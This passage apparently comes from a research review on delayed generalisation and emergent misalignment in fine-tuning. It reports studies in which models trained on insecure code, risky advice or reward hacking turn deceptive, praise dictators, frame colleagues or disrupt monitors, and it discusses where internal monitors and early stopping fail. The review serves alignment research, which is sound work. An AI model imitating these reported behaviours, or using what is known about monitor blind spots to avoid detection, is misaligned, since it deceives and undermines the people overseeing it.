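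*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, October 2026) shows mathematically how a delay can arise without weight decay. Its model classifies examples using one weak feature that always gives the right answer and many random features that don't. By chance, some random features correlate with the training labels, so the model quickly fits most of the training data with them. It learns the reliable feature much more slowly because that feature has a small scale and its coefficient starts near zero.

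Let $\varepsilon$ be the strength of the reliable feature and $\gamma$ here the number of random features divided by the number of examples. If $\gamma$ is below 1, the coefficient $\theta$ on the reliable feature approximately follows

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = 2\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\,\theta(1-\theta).$$

This is the same S-shaped growth that Saxe and colleagues derived for a mode in a deep linear network. The time for $\theta$ to grow from $\theta_0$ to a level $\delta$ high enough for good test accuracy is

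$$T \approx \frac{1}{2\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}\,\ln\frac{\delta\,(1-\theta_0)}{\theta_0\,(1-\delta)}.$$

With 400 examples, 360 random features and a strength of 0.01, the fraction in front is 500. Reaching 95% test accuracy requires $\delta$ of about 0.83, so training from $\theta_0 = 0.01$ takes about 3,100 units of time to get there. Most of the fitting to random features takes far less. In this model, weight decay lengthens the delay, and too much of it prevents the model from reaching 95%.

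These units are steps multiplied by the learning rate under plain gradient descent. Nobody can convert them into steps for a language model trained with AdamW, so the formula can't rule out a similar delay in DPO. A reliable but weakly represented preference could plausibly emerge late, after the model has reduced its loss using other features of the answers.

A developer would have some warning, though, because in this model and in the arithmetic tasks, performance throughout the delay is good on training examples but poor on held-out ones. That gap has little chance to develop during the first pass through a preference dataset, when every batch is new to the model. If the training and held-out margins rise together, the model is probably not in the middle of such a delay, at least on examples like those in the dataset.

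### Delayed generalisation in pretraining

Language models see most of their pretraining text about once, so the original definition of grokking doesn't apply. Two studies adapt it in different ways.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model that sends each input through a selection of smaller subnetworks called experts. They counted a training text as memorised once the model's loss on it was low and stayed close to its final value. A text that resembles earlier ones can meet this definition before the model has trained on it. To measure generalisation, they lightly instruction-tuned each checkpoint and tested it on mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge.

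They grouped the training texts by when the model memorised them, and the test questions by when its answers became consistently correct. After matching training and test groups with similar content, they found that test accuracy rose sharply some time after the training loss had levelled off. The delay tended to be longer for groups that the model memorised later. They call this local grokking because different parts of the data go through it at different times.

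The delays are more informative than the sharp rises, because if a group contains only questions that the model starts to answer correctly at a certain checkpoint, the group's accuracy has to jump there, even if accuracy on the whole test improves smoothly. With ten checkpoints, the timing is approximate.

Li and colleagues also propose a way to monitor generalisation without a test set. The experts the model used for a text kept changing after it had memorised that text. Similar texts began to follow more similar paths through the model, and each path became more consistent from layer to layer. Li and colleagues report that both measures correlate strongly with test performance. Unlike Nanda and colleagues' measures, they can be used without understanding the finished mechanism. But they track general ability on these tests, and a model could use more similar paths without its values becoming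 better or worse.

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, stay closer to the original definition by comparing examples that the model has and hasn't seen. They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps and tested whether the models preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. For each pair of sentences, they identified the short phrase that contains the grammatical contrast. A pair counts as exposed if either version of its phrase appeared word for word in the training text, and as unexposed otherwise. The lag is the number of steps between when a model reaches 80% accuracy on exposed pairs and when it does so on unexposed pairs.

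Six kinds of contrast met all the requirements, including that the models learned them neither too early nor too late to measure. For five of them, in at least two of three seeds, the lag was longer than random splits of the same size would explain. The sixth showed no lag. The order of the two groups was therefore fairly consistent across runs, and it generally held in the larger and smaller models too.

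The random splits rule out group size as the explanation, but not differences in difficulty. Exposed phrases probably contain more common words, which could make them easier even if the model had never seen the exact phrase. A phrase also counts as exposed if it appears anywhere in the 2,000 steps, even after the model has begun to get it right. The result is reasonable evidence that grammar generalises from familiar phrases to unfamiliar ones, but weaker evidence that the models first memorise individual phrases.

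Muckatira and colleagues criticise Li and colleagues for fine-tuning the checkpoints before testing them, since the fine-tuning might contribute to the pattern. Their own models needed no fine-tuning, but they were much smaller, and training stopped after about 200 million tokens. In both studies, generalisation lags behind performance on the training text. Neither study shows a model generalising in one way and then switching to another, the change that would overturn an earlier test of its values.

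### The sceptical case and the missing experiment

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) argues that grokking has little practical relevance. Most demonstrations use small algorithmic datasets, and the effect usually weakens as the dataset grows. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) induced grokking on images, language and molecules, but Jeffares and van der Schaar point out that this required starting weights much larger than normal. They also note that some of the sudden jumps come from measuring accuracy, which can stay flat while the loss improves gradually.

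The newer pretraining studies don't refute this argument, because they find delays only after loosening the definition of grokking. The argument is even stronger for fine-tuning, since developers start from pretrained weights, use low learning rates and rarely repeat the data many times. But Jeffares and van der Schaar also cite evidence that performance on unfamiliar kinds of data and resistance to adversarial inputs can keep improving after ordinary validation performance levels off. This is more relevant to values than the original form of grokking, because a model's response to an unusual request could keep changing after its held-out preference margins have stopped. A developer who tested only the margins would miss that change.

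A brief search of preprints found no demonstration of grokking on preference or value data, but the search was too narrow to rule one out. A direct test would be to train a model on a small set of value-related pairs for thousands of passes, with different amounts of weight decay, and track its performance on held-out pairs and unfamiliar requests. If the delay law applies and the change in the weights stays the same, doubling the weight decay should roughly halve any delay.

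Late changes in fine-tuning could also have causes that the delay law doesn't cover. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow flawed task leads to broad bad behaviour. "Emergent Misalignment: Narrow Finetuning Can Produce Broadly Misaligned LLMs", which first reported the effect, compares its late onset to grokking, but similar learning curves don't establish a shared mechanism.

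## When broad misalignment appears during narrow fine-tuning

Researchers have tracked emergent misalignment during training more closely than almost any other change in a model's values. Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered it by fine-tuning GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. When the training prompts presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared, so the code alone doesn't explain it.

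The measured rate of misalignment depends heavily on the questions asked. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had selected, but 6% of the time on 48 questions they had registered in advance, as Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) argues that emergent misalignment is better understood as changes in several separate behaviours, among which deception increases especially consistently across models. Any estimate of when misalignment begins therefore applies only to the test used to measure it.

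### Late onset after training on insecure code

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, examined when emergent misalignment appears in 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and another on secure code, for about 40 steps, with two seeds for all but one model. Each copy then completed 240 sentences three times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. For example, given "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", the copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the copy trained on insecure code described confronting the person with a gun.

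The comparison with the secure copy removes any damage that fine-tuning on code does by itself. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a run as emergently misaligned if the insecure copy scored significantly lower. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B met this standard on both seeds, and three other models met it on one. For these seven runs, they then looked for the last safe step, meaning the latest checkpoint without a significant difference:

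| Run, from earliest to latest onset | Share of task learned by the last safe step | Last safe step (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 100 | 93.3% | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 200 | 100% | 8 |
| Qwen3-235B, seed 200 | 75.1% | 12 |
| Qwen3-235B, seed 100 | 96.6% | 24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, seed 200 | 87.2% | 28 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base, seed 200 | 100% | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, seed 200 | 98.5% | 36 |

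On average, the models had learned 93% of the task of writing insecure code by their last safe step. "Late" therefore means after most of the task learning, not necessarily near the end of the run. DeepSeek-V3.1's last safe step came a fifth of the way through the run, but by then the model had learned almost everything the task test could measure.

The timing matches across the two DeepSeek-V3.1 runs but not across the two Qwen3-235B runs. A developer who found that one Qwen run was safe until step 24 and stopped the other at the same step would have trained it for 12 steps past its last safe checkpoint.

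The yes-or-no labels may exaggerate the difference between seeds. All three models that met the standard on only one seed also scored lower on the other after training on insecure code. For Llama-3.1-70B, that difference was 0.99 points, and its p-value of 0.051 just missed the 0.05 cut-off. Qwen3-30B-Base met the standard on its affected seed with a nearly identical difference of 1.00 points. Some runs that look unaffected may therefore have a real effect that the test was too noisy to detect.

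### How safe a safe checkpoint is

The same problem affects the last safe step, because a test can miss a real effect. Choosing the latest checkpoint without a significant difference makes the problem worse. Suppose a real effect is present at four checkpoints in a row and each test independently has an 80% chance of detecting it. There is a 59% chance that at least one test will miss it, and the latest checkpoint where that happens will then be wrongly labeled safe.

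Schreiber and Goldstein checked for hidden effects by giving the early-stopped models hostile system prompts, which are instructions that set a model's role before the conversation begins. They compared these models with the copies trained on secure code and the fully trained insecure copies:

| Share of misaligned answers | Secure code | Stopped early | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, "evil" prompt | 36% | 45% | 74% |
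| Qwen3-235B, three hostile prompts | 21–27% | 43–48% | 52–53% |

Under these prompts, the early-stopped DeepSeek model was about a quarter of the way from the secure copy to the fully trained one, and the early-stopped Qwen model was about three quarters of the way. Early stopping seems to have prevented most of the change in DeepSeek, but in Qwen it mostly kept the change from showing under ordinary prompts. Developers who rely on early stopping should therefore also test the chosen checkpoint with hostile prompts.

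Early stopping also requires access to checkpoints, which OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not provide. Schreiber and Goldstein instead trained GPT-4o with 3% of the default learning rate. This reduced the gap between the insecure and secure copies from 2.38 to 0.56 points while keeping 97.7% of the task performance.

Late onset also depends on the training data. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned the 12 models on reckless medical advice, all became misaligned on the same sentence test. The last safe step was between 1 and 4 for 11 models, and the twelfth had no safe checkpoint. Stopping early enough to avoid misalignment always meant giving up much of the training. They attribute the difference to subject matter, since reckless medical advice directly teaches the disregard for people's safety that the sentence test measures.

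### Whether truthfulness or general alignment fails first

Schreiber and Goldstein also tested the models trained on insecure code for truthfulness, using TruthfulQA. They suggest that behaviours closer in meaning to the training task deteriorate first. Writing insecure code without saying so resembles deception, so truthfulness should decline before general alignment. More runs did lose truthfulness, 13 compared with 7 for alignment. But the timing in the five runs that lost both doesn't support the proposed order:

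| Run | Last safe step, alignment | Last safe step, truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 100 | 8 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 200 | 8 | 8 |
| Qwen3-235B, seed 200 | 12 | 36 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, seed 200 | 28 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, seed 200 | 36 | 3 |

Alignment failed first in three runs, truthfulness failed first in one, and both failed at the same time in the fifth. If the truthfulness test were less sensitive, it would detect every failure too late, but this would not easily explain why truthfulness failed so much earlier than alignment in DeepSeek-V3.1-Base. That model's timing also varied between seeds. On seed 100, it stayed truthful until step 20 and never became significantly misaligned on the sentence test.

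Five runs are too few to establish how often the order changes. Still, this is one of the few direct comparisons of when two values change in the same training run, and it provides no evidence of a fixed order across models.

### The search for a sudden transition

If misalignment arose through an abrupt internal reorganisation, developers might be able to detect the reorganisation itself. Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for one in a very small LoRA adapter, whose added weights amount to a single direction. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) report in *An Emergent Mirage* that Turner and colleagues found a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour.

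Turner and colleagues' method tracks how the adapter's direction vector $v_t$ turns during training. At each step $t$, it compares the vector's position five steps earlier with its position five steps later:

$$c_t = \cos\big(v_{t-5}-v_t,\; v_{t+5}-v_t\big).$$

If the vector moves in a straight line, the two differences point in opposite directions and $c_t$ is −1. If it doubles back, $c_t$ is +1, so a spike in $c_t$ marks a sharp turn.

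Rao and colleagues applied this method to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, training it on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. They saw a spike around step 200 of the first phase, but it did not coincide with a rise in misaligned answers, and later phases had no comparable spike. They also did not find the clear spike in gradient size that Turner and colleagues had reported. These results come from one model and mainly one dataset, but they are evidence against using either signal as a general warning sign of misalignment.

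Rao and colleagues also found that an apparent change in values can depend on style. At first, about 40 examples of safe advice seemed to realign the model, and it stayed aligned even when they trained it on risky advice again. But this was largely because the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, renewed training on risky advice made the model misaligned again.

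Arnold and Lörch (2025) divided the overall change in behaviour into parts. According to Schreiber and Goldstein's summary, changes in style and persona peaked first, while alignment deteriorated last and made up only about 3% of the total change. Gao and colleagues' preference pairs suggest a similar order, since the easiest pairs depended on tone.

Other evidence suggests a gradual process. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) measured misalignment against training loss instead of training steps. In most combinations of model and dataset, misalignment rose logarithmically as the loss fell, with some fluctuation.

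Zhang and colleagues also tried to steer Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to a better outcome by changing the learning rate schedule. Some schedules lowered the rate smoothly, while others restarted it or cycled it up and down. They looked for pairs of runs in which one run fitted the risky financial advice better than the other but also stayed more aligned. The largest such gap shrank as they sampled more answers, as random error would. For this model and dataset, how far training had progressed mattered more than the learning rate schedule.

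This complicates the claim that misalignment comes from training too long. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment, the task test could not measure further learning once a model scored 100%, but the model might have continued to fit the training data more closely. If misalignment grows with each reduction in loss, it may have been growing throughout training, including after the task score reached 100%.

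### Signals available at the first step

Nadaf tested whether the starting model already contains information about what will change. The experiment used prompts unrelated to the training data, each with a misaligned and an aligned continuation of similar length. For each prompt $i$, the margin $M_i$ is the log-probability of the misaligned continuation minus that of the aligned one. This resembles a DPO margin, except that a higher value means a stronger preference for the misaligned continuation, and it doesn't use a reference model.

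Before training, Nadaf calculated how strongly the first update would push each margin:

$$R_i = \nabla M_i(\theta_0)\cdot u, \qquad u = -\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla L(\theta_0)\big),$$

where $\theta_0$ is the starting weights and $L$ is the loss on the fine-tuning data. The formula uses only the sign of each gradient because Adam's first step moves every weight by about the same amount. A positive $R_i$ means that the step makes the misaligned continuation relatively more likely.

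Nadaf then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and measured the margins at six checkpoints. The correlation between $R_i$ and the actual movement was between 0.77 and 0.80, so $R_i$ explained about 60% of the variation between prompts. The slope was almost the same at step 20 as at step 375. The predictable differences between prompts had therefore formed by step 20, although the margins could have kept rising by the same amount on every prompt without changing the slope.

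This is good evidence that the starting model helps determine which questions fine-tuning affects most. Zhang and colleagues found something similar in other Qwen models, where internal activity before fine-tuning explained 20% to 50% of the variation between questions in alignment scores after fine-tuning.

However, Nadaf's reading would be a poor warning that a dataset is dangerous, because most of the signal also appears with harmless data. The readings for insecure code and for the same code presented as teaching material correlated at 0.99, and the insecure version's average was only about 7% higher. Relative to the size of the update, ordinary harmless chat raised the margins more than insecure code did.

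The models' answers did not show the expected difference either. After fine-tuning, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the teaching version. The reading could help a developer choose which questions to monitor, but not decide whether the data are safe.

In another experiment, Nadaf identified a persona subspace, a small set of directions along which the model's internal activity differs when it reads the same text as the words of a reckless speaker rather than a cautious one. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had almost no effect. Removing the persona directions from an already misaligned model reduced misalignment by only 36%.

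This suggests that intervening during training can work much better than intervening afterwards. But the model trained without the persona directions also failed to learn the bad advice, so the method may have worked by blocking most of what the data taught. The experiment also doesn't show whether a brief correction at an early checkpoint would last.

### Whether internal monitors give advance warning

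Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tested a misalignment alarm based on a model's internal activity. They identified directions in that activity for seven traits, including honesty, sycophancy and power-seeking. Every 10 steps, they measured how far the model had moved along each direction and used this to estimate its current rate of misaligned answers. The alarm went off when the estimate passed 6%.

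They fitted a separate monitor for each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and tested the monitors on three held-out datasets, with three seeds each. The monitors missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 2.0% of the safe ones. Among the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the measured rate passed 6% in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four, so the median lead was zero steps.

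The monitor is a useful check that takes little compute, since the model doesn't have to generate answers for another model to grade. An earlier signal may still exist, even though the monitor gave no advance warning. Nghiem and colleagues trained it to estimate the current rate, so an accurate monitor should go off just as the rate passes the threshold. To find out how much warning the internal traits can give, they would need to train it to predict the rate at a later checkpoint.

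*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports a possible earlier signal in GPT-4o, an internal feature associated with a "toxic persona". The feature was active in every emergently misaligned model examined, and it sometimes revealed that a training procedure caused misalignment before sampled answers did. But that comparison is between training procedures, so it does not show how many steps of warning the feature would give within a single run.

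### How a steady change can look late and sudden

Late onset, a rapid rise and an early internal signal can all come from one gradual process. In this invented example, the margin is the log-odds of a bad answer, and it starts at −6 and rises by 0.1 at every step. The logistic function $\sigma$ converts the margin into the share of bad answers:

| Step | Margin | Bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% |
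| 20 | −4 | 2% |
| 40 | −2 | 12% |
| 60 | 0 | 50% |
| 80 | 2 | 88% |

The margin rises by 2 every 20 steps, but the share of bad answers rises by less than 2 percentage points in the first 20 steps and by 38 between steps 40 and 60. Someone who samples answers would see little change for a long time and then a sharp increase, but could detect the change from the beginning by measuring the margin.

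The step at which misalignment appears to begin also depends on how many answers are sampled. Suppose a control model stays at 0.2% bad answers. In the same training run, the difference between the models would typically become significant around step 16 with 720 answers from each, but not until about step 28 with 100 answers from each.

A hostile prompt can reveal the hidden part of the change. If it added 3 to the margin, it would raise the share of bad answers from 0.2% to 5% at the start, but from 2% to 27% at step 20. This is roughly what happened with Qwen3-235B, whose early-stopped version looked safe under ordinary prompts and much less safe under hostile ones. A question that started with a margin of −4 instead of −6 would reach each rate of bad answers 20 steps earlier, so bad answers could appear at different times for different questions, but in a predictable order.

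The example shows that the findings are compatible, but it doesn't show that real margins rise in a straight line. In Nadaf's runs, the predictable differences between prompts stopped growing by step 20. Nghiem and colleagues found that internal traits drifted for roughly 60 steps with LoRA, but reached their full extent within 10 steps when training updated all the weights. The early-stopped DeepSeek model was relatively resistant to a hostile prompt, which also suggests that most of its change really came later.

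Researchers could distinguish a threshold effect from an abrupt change by measuring both margins and sampled answers at every step, with several seeds. If the margin rose smoothly while the answers seemed to jump, the apparent jump would come from how they measured behaviour. If the margin also jumped, at the same point in each run, developers would have a real transition to watch for.

### Misalignment during reinforcement learning

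Emergent misalignment can also develop without example answers to copy. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning model o3-mini for giving incorrect answers about health, law and car maintenance, or for writing insecure code. As training continued, the model became more misaligned but also less coherent, so the researchers reported results from the last checkpoint that was still mostly coherent.

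In a more realistic experiment, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained models in coding environments that Anthropic uses to develop its products. Models that learned to reward hack then behaved badly in unrelated tests. At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce this result with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

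In one version, they first trained four models on about 70,000 synthetic documents that described ways to cheat on coding tests. They then used reinforcement learning on coding problems where these tricks worked, with two seeds per model. Both Olmo models learned to cheat on both seeds, while both GPT-OSS models failed to learn it on either. The broader effects on the Olmo models were less consistent:

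| Model and seed | Average misalignment over six tests | "Frame Colleague" test | "Monitor Disruption" test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, seed 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, seed 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

The two seeds of each model have similar averages but different patterns of misbehaviour. In both models, seed 1 did worse on "Frame Colleague" and seed 2 did worse on "Monitor Disruption". The effect was also narrow in the most misaligned run, where "Frame Colleague" alone accounts for nearly 11 points of the 12.8-point average.

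Reward hacking was only one cause of these scores. The synthetic documents had made Olmo 32B more misaligned before reinforcement learning began. Olmo 7B also became slightly more misaligned in a control run where cheating was impossible.

For most runs, Golechha and colleagues tested one checkpoint, from soon after cheating peaked. The seeds may therefore differ in how quickly misalignment followed the cheating, or in how misaligned they would eventually become. Testing every checkpoint in both runs would distinguish between these possibilities.

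## Forecasting the outcome of fine-tuning

A forecast is a stricter test of predictability than an explanation, because researchers can't adjust it once they have seen the result. Forecasters of fine-tuning differ in what they may see. Some read only the training data, some examine the starting model, and others watch the first part of the run. Each has a simple alternative that costs almost nothing, and a method is useful only if it does better:

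| What the forecaster may see | Simple forecast to beat |
|---|---|
| Training data | The trait will appear as often as it usually does after fine-tuning |
| Starting model | Fine-tuning will change nothing, or every test question will get the average score |
| First part of the run | The final model will be like this checkpoint |

Persistence, the forecast in the last row, is hard to beat once a run has levelled off, but it fails when a change comes late. In every run that Schreiber and Goldstein found to be emergently misaligned, a persistence forecast made at the last safe checkpoint would have wrongly predicted a safe final model.

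### Forecasts from the training data

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces AlignmentForecastBench, a benchmark for forecasts made before training starts. (These are not the Chen and colleagues who measured ranking accuracy after DPO.) The benchmark has more than 5,000 questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes such as deception and sycophancy. Each question asks whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will make a given failure mode more common.

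Ten of the datasets contain 1,000 examples of one flaw in one field, such as business advice that praises bad plans. Six contain harmless questions and answers. The other 16 come from two ordinary instruction datasets, and ten of those 16 have bad examples mixed in.

To measure the outcomes, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the models with SFT, then asked them 200 multiple-choice questions for each failure mode and sampled 20 answers to each question. One option in four was misaligned. They counted a failure mode as having "emerged" if the model picked the misaligned options significantly more often than before fine-tuning and the increase was larger than the same model's usual drift after harmless fine-tuning.

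Their forecaster combines four signals:

- The base rate $\alpha$ is how often the failure mode emerged in the cases used to build the forecaster.
- The coherence score $\gamma$ measures how consistently the dataset pushes a model towards the failure mode. GPT-5 samples 100 to 200 of the examples and writes a short report on their flaws, and Gemini 2.5 Pro uses the report to give the score.
- The spillover score $B$ is the highest coherence score that the dataset gets for any failure mode. It allows for the possibility that data teaching one kind of bad behaviour will also cause others.
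- The susceptibility $b$ is how often the starting model already picks the misaligned option.

Logistic regression turns these into a probability:

$$\hat p = \sigma(-1.97 + 0.96\,\alpha - 0.50\,\gamma + 2.40\,B - 0.19\,b).$$

Here each signal is measured in standard deviations above or below its average. If all four signals are average, the forecast is $\sigma(-1.97)$, or 12%. For a dataset one standard deviation above average on both $\gamma$ and $B$, the forecast rises to 48%. If the failure mode's base rate is also one standard deviation above average, the forecast rises to 71%.

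$B$ is the largest of the $\gamma$ scores, so the two are almost the same variable, with a correlation of 0.97. The negative weight on $\gamma$ therefore doesn't mean that consistently bad data is safer. When Chen and colleagues dropped $\gamma$, the forecasts were just as good.

### How accurate the forecasts are

Chen and colleagues tested the forecaster on the five most capable models and nine datasets, none of which they had used to build it. This resembles the situation of a developer who has results from older models and wants to predict how a stronger one will respond to new data. The failure mode appeared in 95 of the 426 test cases (22%).

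Chen and colleagues report three measures, including balanced accuracy and AUROC. Balanced accuracy is the share of correct yes-or-no forecasts on a version of the test set in which the failure mode emerged in half of the cases. The forecaster got 69.7% right, compared with 50% for guessing. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen case where the failure mode emerged gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case where it did not. The forecaster scored 0.801, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Frontier language models that the researchers simply prompted for a forecast scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

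AUROC depends only on the ranking, so halving every forecast would leave it unchanged. The Brier score also measures whether the probabilities are right:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i - y_i)^2,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the failure mode emerged in case $i$ and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.7 adds 0.09 to the sum if the failure mode emerges and 0.49 if it doesn't.

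| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Constant forecast of 22% | 0.500 | 0.173 |
| Base rate of the failure mode | 0.713 | 0.153 |
| Base rate and susceptibility | 0.736 | 0.148 |
| Open model fine-tuned on past outcomes | 0.682 | 0.165 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given all four signals | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| Logistic regression on all four signals | 0.801 | 0.134 |

A constant forecast of 22% has a Brier score of $0.22 \times 0.78$, or about 0.172. The Brier score of 0.134 is about 22% lower than that, but only about 12% lower than the score from forecasting the base rate of each failure mode, which is a harder baseline. Given the same signals, GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI, ranked the cases almost as well as the regression, but its probabilities scored worse than the constant forecast.

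The base rate bears directly on whether fine-tuning changes values in a regular way. Within a single dataset, it gives an average AUROC of 0.824 without any information about what the data contain. The failure modes that emerged most often in weaker models also tended to emerge in stronger models trained on different data. This pattern concerns which traits appear by the end of training, not when they appear, but it holds across models more convincingly than most of the evidence on learning order.

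For a single failure mode, the base rate can't distinguish between datasets, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. The base rate and susceptibility together have an AUROC of 0.700, and adding the two scores from reading the data raises this to 0.792. A developer choosing between datasets would need those two scores, while one who has already chosen and wants to know which failure modes to test for could mostly use the base rates.

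The forecaster is much weaker at predicting differences between models. Only $b$ depends on the model, and its contribution was small and statistically fragile. Yet up to 40% of the variation in outcomes, including some measurement noise, was specific to particular combinations of model and dataset. The AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90 over 200 random choices of which models and datasets to hold out.

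### Whether the forecasts help in open-ended conversations

The benchmark's outcomes all come from multiple-choice questions, so a good score doesn't show that the forecaster can predict how a model behaves in conversation. Chen and colleagues tested this indirectly by using the forecasts to clean training data. They took 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset, and a classifier removed 244 examples that showed the behaviours with high forecasts.

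They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and tested it with Petri, a tool in which one model holds a long conversation with the model under test. Another model scores the tested model's behaviour from 1 to 10, where higher is more concerning. The average was 2.82 before fine-tuning, 2.95 after training on all the data and 2.91 after training on the filtered data. Even with 1,500 conversations per version, the difference of 0.04 between the two fine-tuned versions was indistinguishable from zero. In shorter conversations of up to 10 turns, the filtered version scored slightly worse than the unfiltered one.

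On the multiple-choice questions, filtering did reduce misalignment, but removing the same number of examples at random makes a revealing comparison:

| Rise in misaligned answers (percentage points) | All data | Forecast-based filter | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

Removing a random quarter of the data doubled the rise in Qwen3.5-4B and nearly halved it in GPT-4.1. Random removal should have little systematic effect, so ordinary variation between runs may be as large as the effect of the filter. UltraChat also contains little that could make a model misaligned. When Chen and colleagues replaced a tenth of the data with sycophantic examples, filtering reduced the rise by 26% in Qwen3.5-4B and 59% in Nemotron-3 Super. These results leave open whether the forecasts predict open-ended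 behaviour, because a forecast can be correct even if a filter based on it removes the wrong examples.

### Forecasts from the starting model

The simplest predictor, how the starting model already behaves, did poorly in AlignmentForecastBench. This measure, called susceptibility, had an AUROC of 0.410 on its own, which is worse than guessing. Within each failure mode, susceptibility was negatively related to emergence. Chen and colleagues attribute this mainly to how they define emergence. They score it as the increase over the starting rate, so a higher starting rate leaves a smaller measured increase. The models picked the misaligned option only about 3% of the time before fine-tuning, so they still had room to get worse.

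A model's internal activity contains more information than its answers. Zhang and colleagues used it to predict which questions would get the most harmful answers after fine-tuning on risky financial advice or insecure code. They ran each test question through the starting model without generating an answer and recorded the internal state $a_i$, a long list of numbers. They then chose 150 random directions $d_j$ and calculated

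$$v_{ij} = (a_i \cdot d_j)^2,$$

which measures how strongly question $i$ activates direction $j$. Lasso regression, which ignores inputs that don't help much, predicted each question's harmlessness score from these 150 numbers. The table shows the results for the chat model just before fine-tuning, using its state at the last word fragment of the question.

| Training data and test questions | Share of variation explained ($R^2$) | Typical error (points out of 100) | Error when predicting the average |
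|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advice, general questions | 0.39 | 20.6 | 26.5 |
| Financial advice, harmful requests | 0.49 | 17.1 | 24.1 |
| Insecure code, harmful requests | 0.38 | 18.6 | 24.0 |

States from the pretrained model, before chat training, worked about as well. Its answers were less informative. On these two sets of questions, its harmlessness scores correlated with those of the misaligned models at about 0.30 on average, which corresponds to explaining about 9% of the variation.

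This is useful evidence that the starting model helps determine where misalignment appears, but developers can't yet use the method to forecast misalignment before training. Zhang and colleagues fitted the regression to scores from the fine-tuned model and tested it on other questions put to that same model. A forecast would need a regression fitted to earlier fine-tuning runs. That regression would also need to predict better than one based on an unrelated model's representation of the questions. If both predicted equally well, the predictions might depend only on the subject of each question.

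Zhang and colleagues offer a possible reason why some questions change more predictably than others. Questions that the starting model represented similarly to the training prompts also shifted in a direction more similar to that of the prompts during fine-tuning. In a middle layer, this initial similarity explained about 84% of the variation in how similar the shifts were, compared with 3% for random directions. The relationship was much weaker in the last layer and when they averaged over all the word fragments in a question. It also concerns changes in internal states, which don't necessarily make the answers more harmful.

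Nadaf comes closer to a forecast, using a measurement of the first update that predicted changes in the margins almost equally well at step 20 and step 375.

### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes how researchers find these vectors by prompting a model to show a trait, prompting it to suppress the trait, and taking the difference between its internal states. The vectors predicted the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning produced. Adding a vector to the model's activity induced misalignment, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment.

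To forecast from a dataset, a developer can run the starting model over the training answers and measure how far their internal states lie along each vector. The measurement for answer $i$ is the projection

$$p_i = \frac{h_i \cdot v}{\|v\|},$$

where $h_i$ is the model's internal state for the answer and $v$ is the persona vector. Suppose the training answers have an average projection of 3.1 on the sycophancy vector, while the model's own answers to the same prompts average 1.2. Training should then make the model more sycophantic, because it moves the model towards answers that lie further in that direction. If the two averages were equal, the forecast would be no change, even if both were high.

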